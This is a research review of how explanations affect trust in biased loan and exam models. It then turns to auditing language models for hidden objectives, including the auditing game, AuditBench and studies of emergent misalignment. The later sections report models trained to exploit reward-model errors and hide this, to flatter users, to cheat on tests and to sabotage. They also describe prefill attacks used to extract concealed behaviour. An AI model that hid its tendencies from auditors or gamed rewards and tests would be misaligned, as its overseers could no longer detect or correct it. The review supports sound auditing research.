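Someone who only has to decide whether to follow a model's advice needs an explanation that makes them warier of a biased model, but not a diagnosis as exact as a developer's. Yet *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) points out that researchers who design visual explanations have traditionally aimed to increase trust, and argues that such displays should support scepticism too.

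The results of two recent studies seem to conflict. In one, people who better understood a biased loan model trusted it less, while in the other, people who saw more information about a biased exam model trusted it more.

### Six charts of a loan model biased by sex

Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts in machine learning, for *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* The researchers trained a model on census records to recommend loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On test records, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

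Each participant saw seven scenarios. Three showed a man, three showed a woman, and one showed a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations. In the first part of the study, 438 people each used one of six charts. LIME, ELI5 and two SHAP charts showed how much each predictor contributed. Ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles plotted how the prediction would change if one predictor changed and the others stayed the same. Anchors gave an if-then rule.

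The comprehension score counts correct answers about the recommendation, the most important predictor, and the direction of the predictors' effects. The perceived-bias score counts critical answers to four questions per scenario, for a maximum of 28. The trust score combines ratings of the model's accuracy with willingness to rely on it.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
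| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Participants scored much higher on comprehension with the charts that showed each predictor's contribution than with the other two. However, the test favoured these charts, because two of its three questions were about information they display directly. The paper acknowledges that CP profiles are not designed to show which predictor matters most.

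The two SHAP charts show the same numbers, but the waterfall plot gives each predictor its own bar, while the force plot joins them into one. Perceived bias was 2.4 points higher with the force plot, and trust was 6.2 points lower. The difference in perceived bias is almost as large as the 2.7-point gap between the averages for the four attribution charts and for the other two. How a chart is drawn may therefore matter about as much as the kind of explanation it gives.

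### Why better understanding went with lower trust

Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28, which is modest. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this link ran through perceived bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The path through perceived bias is the product of the two:

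0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension

The remaining direct effect was not significant (+0.05, p = 0.49). On this analysis, understanding the model lowered trust because it helped people see the bias. But the analysis cannot establish whether people saw the bias before they lost trust, since someone who already distrusts a model may be quicker to call it unfair.

The perceived-bias score also does not show whether people identified sex as the problem. One of its four questions is whether the model uses all the features it should. A participant who objected that a loan model leaves out existing debts would score a point without noticing sex. Another question is whether the model includes potentially discriminating factors. Participants answered this question after every scenario, so they had a hint from the second scenario onwards.

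### Three experiments on the loan model

To test for cause and effect, the team ran three experiments, each comparing two versions of the survey with about 75 people per version.

The first experiment added explicit values to the CP profiles, which appeared when users moved the mouse over them. The second kept the chart the same but replaced the biased model with a fairer one. The team trained the fairer model under a constraint that limits the difference in approval rates between groups:

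Pr(approved | group 1) − Pr(approved | group 2) < ε

They applied this limit to sex and to people above and below the median age of 37. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.0%.

The third experiment kept the biased model and compared two designs. The more complex one added CP profiles that appeared when users hovered over a predictor, and the simpler one removed the axes.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

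| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using the more complex design instead of the simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

All these effects are in the direction the team expected, but some are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports p < 0.001 for every effect on perceived bias and trust. But with 75 people per version, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.18, and the third experiment's effects on perceived bias and trust would give about 0.10 and 0.22. The reported values are closer to what one would get by treating each person's seven sets of answers as coming from seven different people.

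By the same rough calculation, the second experiment's effects on perceived bias and trust would still be significant, with p-values of about 0.045 and 0.008. That experiment is the most useful of the three because it tests whether trust depends on how fair the model actually is. However, the fairer model may have made different recommendations for the same applicants, and no group saw recommendations without a chart. Participants could therefore have reacted to the recommendations rather than the charts, especially the recommendations for the man and woman who differed only in sex.

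Participants also trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (*d* = 1.26). This link is far stronger than the effect of any chart, although trusting a model may also lead people to expect a favourable decision from it.

Some participants saw bias in the fairer model as well, simply because sex and age were among its predictors. All 19 non-binary participants judged the model discriminatory, whichever version they saw. A chart that lists sex can therefore raise a false alarm. It also gives users a clue they would not have if the model used a proxy for sex instead.

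The study had no data-centric condition, though it asked participants whether they trusted the data behind the model. A table of the training records would have shown that 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. That gap would have understated the model's bias, because women were about a third as likely as men to qualify in the records but only about a seventeenth as likely to get the model's approval.

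### Accurate details about a model that fails Black men

In July 2026, Correll, Havens and Nourani published the opposite result in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model applied a single rule, predicting that Black men would fail the bar exam and all other law graduates would pass.

On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 1.1-percentage-point difference means the rule wrongly failed about 220 more Black men than it correctly failed. Participants who were told the model's accuracy were not told the 94.8% figure.

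Correll and colleagues took the idea of "trust junk", a display that increases trust without a meaningful connection to the model or its data, from *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, a review by Wall, Matzen and colleagues of design choices that affect trust in AI. The review notes that people trust a model more when they hear that it is accurate, even before they see any results, and that explanations containing no information can increase trust as much as real ones. Correll and colleagues tested a subtler case, in which all the information displayed was true.

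The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. They were divided into three groups:

- The baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background on who had built the model.
- The second group (27 people) also saw accuracy figures.
- The third group (28 people) saw all of this, plus histograms showing where the candidate stood on each measure and short profiles of three similar past candidates.

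The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. It also followed the model's errors more often (89.3%, compared with 75.3%). Average trust scores were 16.8 in the baseline group, 20.1 in the second and 25.3 in the third, and only the baseline and third groups differed significantly.

The evidence on fairness is weaker. Of four ratings, only fairness across races differed significantly between groups (p = 0.035). It averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others, so the increase appeared with the accuracy figures, and the histograms and similar cases did not add to it.

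In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised possible unfairness by race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Even so, nobody in the study worked out the rule, though three people, one in each group, named part of the information it used.

### What the researchers left out

Correll and colleagues designed the display to mislead. They left out feature importance scores, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender. They showed the candidate's grades and test scores in detail, which implied that the model used them. They also cite research showing that developers can manipulate attributions to hide a model's use of a protected attribute.

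The similar cases were misleading in another way. They showed whether each past candidate had really passed, not what the model would have predicted. An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the model predicts that a Black man will fail, and the three most similar past candidates are as follows:

| Similar past candidate | Real result | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | Passed | Fail |
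| Black man | Failed | Fail |
| White man | Passed | Pass |

The real results alone suggest that the candidate has mixed prospects and give no sign that the model treats Black men differently. The model's predictions show that it fails both Black men but passes the white man with a similar record. Adding a column for these predictions would turn a reassuring data-centric explanation into a warning.

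The study therefore shows that accurate but irrelevant data can reassure people about a biased model, though not that well-chosen data would fail to warn them. Because each group saw everything the previous group saw plus something more, the study also cannot separate the effects of the similar cases, the histograms and the amount of information on the screen.

### Relevance and amount

The two studies' results are compatible because the displays differed in what they showed about the fault. The attribution charts in the loan study showed sex and its contribution to the prediction. None of the details added in the exam study showed how the model used race or sex. Together, the studies suggest that an explanation's relevance to the fault matters more than how much detail it gives.

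Earlier research gives this rule some support. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a study in which explanations that helped people see an uneven distribution lowered perceived fairness, while those that helped them see an equal one raised it. Data-centric explanations can also warn users. The dataset summaries that Anik and Bunt tested in 2021 lowered trust when they contained red flags, and 22 of 27 participants said the content had affected their trust. One said that "if I did not have the explanations, the results would seem more reliable".

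The amount of information shown can also matter. When Anik and Bunt later compared short and detailed summaries with the same core content, the detailed ones increased trust and perceived fairness, while the short ones sometimes left people with doubts. In *EXMOS*, however, trust did not differ significantly between the three dashboards, even though the hybrid one had the most panels.

The third loan experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. The CP profiles in the more complex design were relevant, since the one for sex showed how the prediction would change if only the applicant's sex changed. "What if" statements with the same kind of information had worked best in the study by Dodge and colleagues. Yet people who had the additional profiles perceived slightly less bias. This may be because they had to open and interpret a plot, whereas a "what if" statement gives the answer in a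 sentence. We can't tell from this experiment, because the simpler design lacked axes as well as the additional profiles.

Users can also miss relevant data that is in plain view, as they did with the link between race and emotion in the training photographs that Penn State describes. They may find it just as hard to see that a predictor is relevant when it is a proxy, as with the women's colleges in the study by Goyal and colleagues. The rule therefore holds only if users can recognise that the information is relevant to the fault.

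Users can recognise a suspicious predictor and still not know which of its predictions are wrong. Among the 600 people who judged biographies for Schoeffer and colleagues, accuracy was 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 59.5% with no highlights. These differences were not significant. Someone who always followed the model would have been right on 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57%.

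### Separating relevance from amount

Neither the loan study nor the exam study varied relevance and amount separately. A new experiment could do this with the bar exam model and a sound model that predicts from grades and test scores. Participants would see only candidates for whom the two models make the same prediction, as Schoeffer and colleagues did with biographies, so any difference in how people judged the models would have to come from the explanations.

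Each participant would see one of four displays:

| | One panel | Five panels |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the fault | The relevant panel | The relevant panel and four irrelevant ones |
| Irrelevant to the fault | One irrelevant panel | Five irrelevant panels |

For half the participants who get explanations, the relevant panel would be data-centric. It would show a table of the model's predictions for past candidates, broken down by race and sex together. With the biased model, the table would show that the model predicts failure for every Black man and nobody else. The other half would see a model-centric panel with each predictor's contribution. A further group would see only the predictions. The loan study had no such group.

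Participants would rate their trust and describe in their own words any unfairness they noticed, and no earlier question would mention discrimination. The main test is whether the relevant panel lowers trust in the biased model more than in the sound one. If the difference between those two effects were 0.3 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,400 participants in total across the four displays to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

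If the rule is right, more people will identify how the model treats Black men when they see one relevant panel than when they see five irrelevant ones. The display that mixes one relevant panel with four irrelevant ones is closest to a real dashboard. If people miss the fault in that display but find it when the relevant panel appears alone, designers would have good reason to remove accurate information that has no bearing on fairness.

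## Finding hidden faults in language models through training data or internals

The loan and exam models used only a handful of predictors, so a designer could say in advance which display would be relevant to the fault. A language model's input can be any text, so an auditor has no short list of predictors to rank or tabulate against the outcome. The training data contain far more text than anyone could read. The fault may also be a general tendency, such as flattering the user, that appears in replies to very different questions.

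Auditors of language models search or rank the training texts instead of charting them, and look for features inside the model instead of scoring its inputs. They can also just prompt the model and read its replies, much as participants in earlier studies saw only a model's predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders

While a language model processes a text, it represents each word by a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in this list rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits the activations into features that are easier to label. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) defines it, an encoder turns the activations *h* into another list of numbers *z*, none of them negative, and a decoder uses *z* to rebuild *h*:

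*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction that represents one feature, and the matching *z* measures how active that feature is. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild *h* accurately from only a few active features, for example by penalising the sum of the *z* values.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from the first two features, with values of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a value of 5. The penalty favours the third feature because 5 is less than 3 + 4. If that feature is most active on texts about chocolate, a person can label it "chocolate".

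An SAE feature is thus a model-centric explanation, but people usually work out what it means by reading data.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a learned tendency in a language model. The researchers generated articles, memos and other documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's replies during training. In one of these errors, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, which would make chocolate a misleading predictor of a good recipe.

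The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. Without any training examples, the model also began to exploit the other five, and even new errors described in its prompt. It had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this tendency.

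Four teams who knew none of this looked for concerning behaviour and its cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample contained 4.5 million texts, of which about 450, or one in 10,000, were planted documents. Someone who read 1,000 texts at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing one.

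| Team | Access | Route to the planted documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | SAE features and prefill attacks | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefill attacks, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

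One researcher found Team 1's solution by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at the features that were most active at the full stop. After inspecting almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that was most active on texts about errors in reward models.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits, such as ending unrelated answers with a film recommendation. It found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject and examined features with similar directions. One of these led the team to some training chats that still contained private notes about the errors, which the developers had forgotten to delete. The team imitated the format of these notes in prefill attacks, which exposed more odd habits. When the team put a list of the habits into a prompt, the eighth most active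 feature was about errors in reward models.

Team 3 made the model begin its replies with private planning notes about what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms for the data. A slightly earlier search for the name "Carlos Mendoza" had found a planted document, but only because the program that wrote the documents kept reusing names.

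Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause. The team could not rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour separately, a possibility the training data would have ruled out.

All three successful teams needed the data to confirm the cause, but they got their first clue from the model's features or replies. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, the researchers write that data access "proved crucial", but they advise against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. If exactly one team had failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was Team 4. Team 4 was also the only team made up of researchers from outside Anthropic.

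Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is also a poor guide to how fast SAEs work, because it is the best result from a larger group. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but they split it in two after one member in New York solved the game before most of the others, who were in California, were awake.

### Eight techniques compared

After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques on the same model. They already knew the answer by then, so their results are better evidence of what each technique can find than of what an auditor would think to try.

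| Technique | Evidence used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Training data | Worked for "AI model", but mostly failed for words describing a particular error |
| Search by meaning | Training data | Often worked for descriptions of an error, but usually failed for examples of the behaviour |
| Prefill attacks | Queries | 11% of replies to one prompt mentioned reward models or the training that uses them |
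| Making the model write as someone other than the assistant | Queries | Revealed the errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and 11.4% when it described the assistant from outside |
| Most active SAE features | Internals | Worked for descriptions and for some examples |
| SAE features that alter the behaviour | Internals | Worked, but with settings that may not suit other models |
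| SAE features active as the assistant's turn begins | Internals | Two of the 83 most consistently active features concerned the errors |
| Random noise in the activations | Internals | Fewer than 1% of replies revealed the errors |

Search by meaning uses a small, separate model to find texts that resemble a query. When the researchers searched for Team 1's sentence, a planted document ranked 20th in the results. Team 1 could have solved the game by reading 20 texts, without looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues concede that this weakens the game as evidence that SAEs are useful in practice.

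SAEs had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. In one reply about wedding rings, the model needlessly gave gold's atomic number. Of about a million SAE features, one linked to the planted documents was the 18th most active on this text. Searching the data for similar replies usually failed, because a reply about jewellery does not resemble an article about reward models. Marks and colleagues note that using SAEs to trace a behaviour to its source in the data is a form of training data attribution.

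A later copy of the model gives some support for this use of SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Making the model write as someone else almost never revealed the errors. However, an SAE never trained on the planted documents contained a feature active both on those documents and when the model exploited the errors. Nobody ran an auditing game with this copy, so it is unknown whether auditors would have noticed the feature, which mostly responds to technical and scientific text.

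### When the auditor is an AI agent

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that choose and operate tools by themselves. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the original game in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and search by meaning were both key to the agent's success. But Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent. Agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so the tools that helped them may not help people.

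The largest comparison of tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026). It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, took the place of a human user and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

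| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only query the model. A helper model wrote many different prompts for each tool, and without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

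Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on chats demonstrating it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models to conceal it. Agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with documents and weaker concealment, but in 22.2% on models with chats and stronger concealment. Tools that read or altered the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger concealment.

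SAEs gave little benefit on average. In one case they raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing features about AI regulation in a model biased against it, but several other tools did better. In another, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the fault. Some human participants in earlier studies also failed to work out what a relevant clue meant.

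*AuditBench* cannot show whether training data or model internals help more, because none of its tools searched the training data. Every model also had a planted fault, so the success rates do not measure false alarms on models without one.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. Agents using this newer tool succeeded in 59% of *AuditBench* runs. On the copy of the auditing-game model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the tendency that caused them.

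Planted faults may differ from those that arise naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of two models and measured which changes to the prompt altered them. Agents then tried to predict the results. Agents given an SAE or another tool for reading activations, as well as the conversation, did no better than agents given only the conversation. The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the suspected cause, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Most of these behaviours were fairly simple, and the researchers think the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones.

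Few of these later tests included people. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models had not learned to hide what they were doing, and the test does not separate the person's contribution from the agent's.

### Tracing a tendency to training examples

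Training a language model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about many others, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which examples contribute most to this. They trained models on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They then applied the influence formula to the models' harmful answers, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained. For career advice, the results were:

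| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The least harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | About 47% |

Removing the fifth of examples that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores contained information that this obvious measure of harm lacked. But filtering did not repair the model, because the remaining examples were also bad advice.

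The ranking also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other subjects. A person could not have known from the texts alone which ones would affect a given model most.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some examples more influential. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the link was only moderate, and filtering by these ratings worked less well than filtering by influence. A user shown the top-ranked examples would probably also struggle to see what they have in common. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) tries to describe what influential examples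 share by using an SAE on model internals.

Reinforcement learning makes causes harder to trace, because the model generates its own training texts and the rewards determine what it learns from them. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a simple fault in a small language model by giving a bonus to some early replies that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded replies had weakened the behaviour, while removing random replies had no effect, so there was a real cause for attribution methods to find.

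They seemed to find it, placing rewarded replies at the top more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs. The reason lies in how the training scores replies to the same prompt:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

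If four replies each earn a reward of 1, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. If one also gets a bonus of 8, the rewards are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the scores become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Here only the bonus produces a gradient, so a method can find the right steps just by checking where the model learned something.

For single replies, the results changed from run to run. In one model, a method that had seemed to pick out the right replies did no better than about chance on a fresh sample. Only the gradient of the nonsense word itself gave a consistent signal. The study covered one small model and one planted word, but this instability matters for audits, where people usually have only one training run to examine. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of attribution may give an incomplete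 view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### Separating the value of data from that of internals

The auditing game left out one combination of access:

| | Queries only | Queries and internals |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Team 4 | No team |
| Training data | Team 3, in practice | Teams 1 and 2 |

A better audit would randomly assign many auditors to all four cells. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide a template in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they vary several resources together and measure how well an audit does with each combination. In their experiments, the number of queries and the size of the auditing program mattered most for estimating a gap between two groups, while access to internals was decisive for detecting answers that a developer had swapped. But by data they mean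 queries to the model, and their auditor is a trained network, so a new audit would have to add training data and human auditors.

In the empty cell, auditors would need SAE features labelled from unrelated public texts, because the usual labels come from training texts and could show them the planted documents. Some faults should be described in documents, some only demonstrated in chats, and some produced by reinforcement learning with no text that mentions them. Searching the data should help most with the first kind, which is the only kind tested in the original game.

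The audit also needs models without the fault. Marks and colleagues made a suitable one in passing. After training on the planted documents alone, their model exploited the errors about as rarely as before. Auditors who found those documents in its training data might wrongly conclude that it had the fault, just as a table of tags would have made both horse classifiers look faulty. Access to internals would be valuable here if it helped auditors tell this model from the faulty one.

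If access to training data raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, about 116 audits across the four cells would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing for an equally large extra benefit from combining data and internals, beyond their separate effects, would take about four times as many. If each audit took ten hours, as it did for Team 3, even 116 audits would require more than 1,100 hours of skilled work. AI agents could run the full set cheaply, and a smaller set of human audits with the same tools would show whether people benefit from the same kinds of access.
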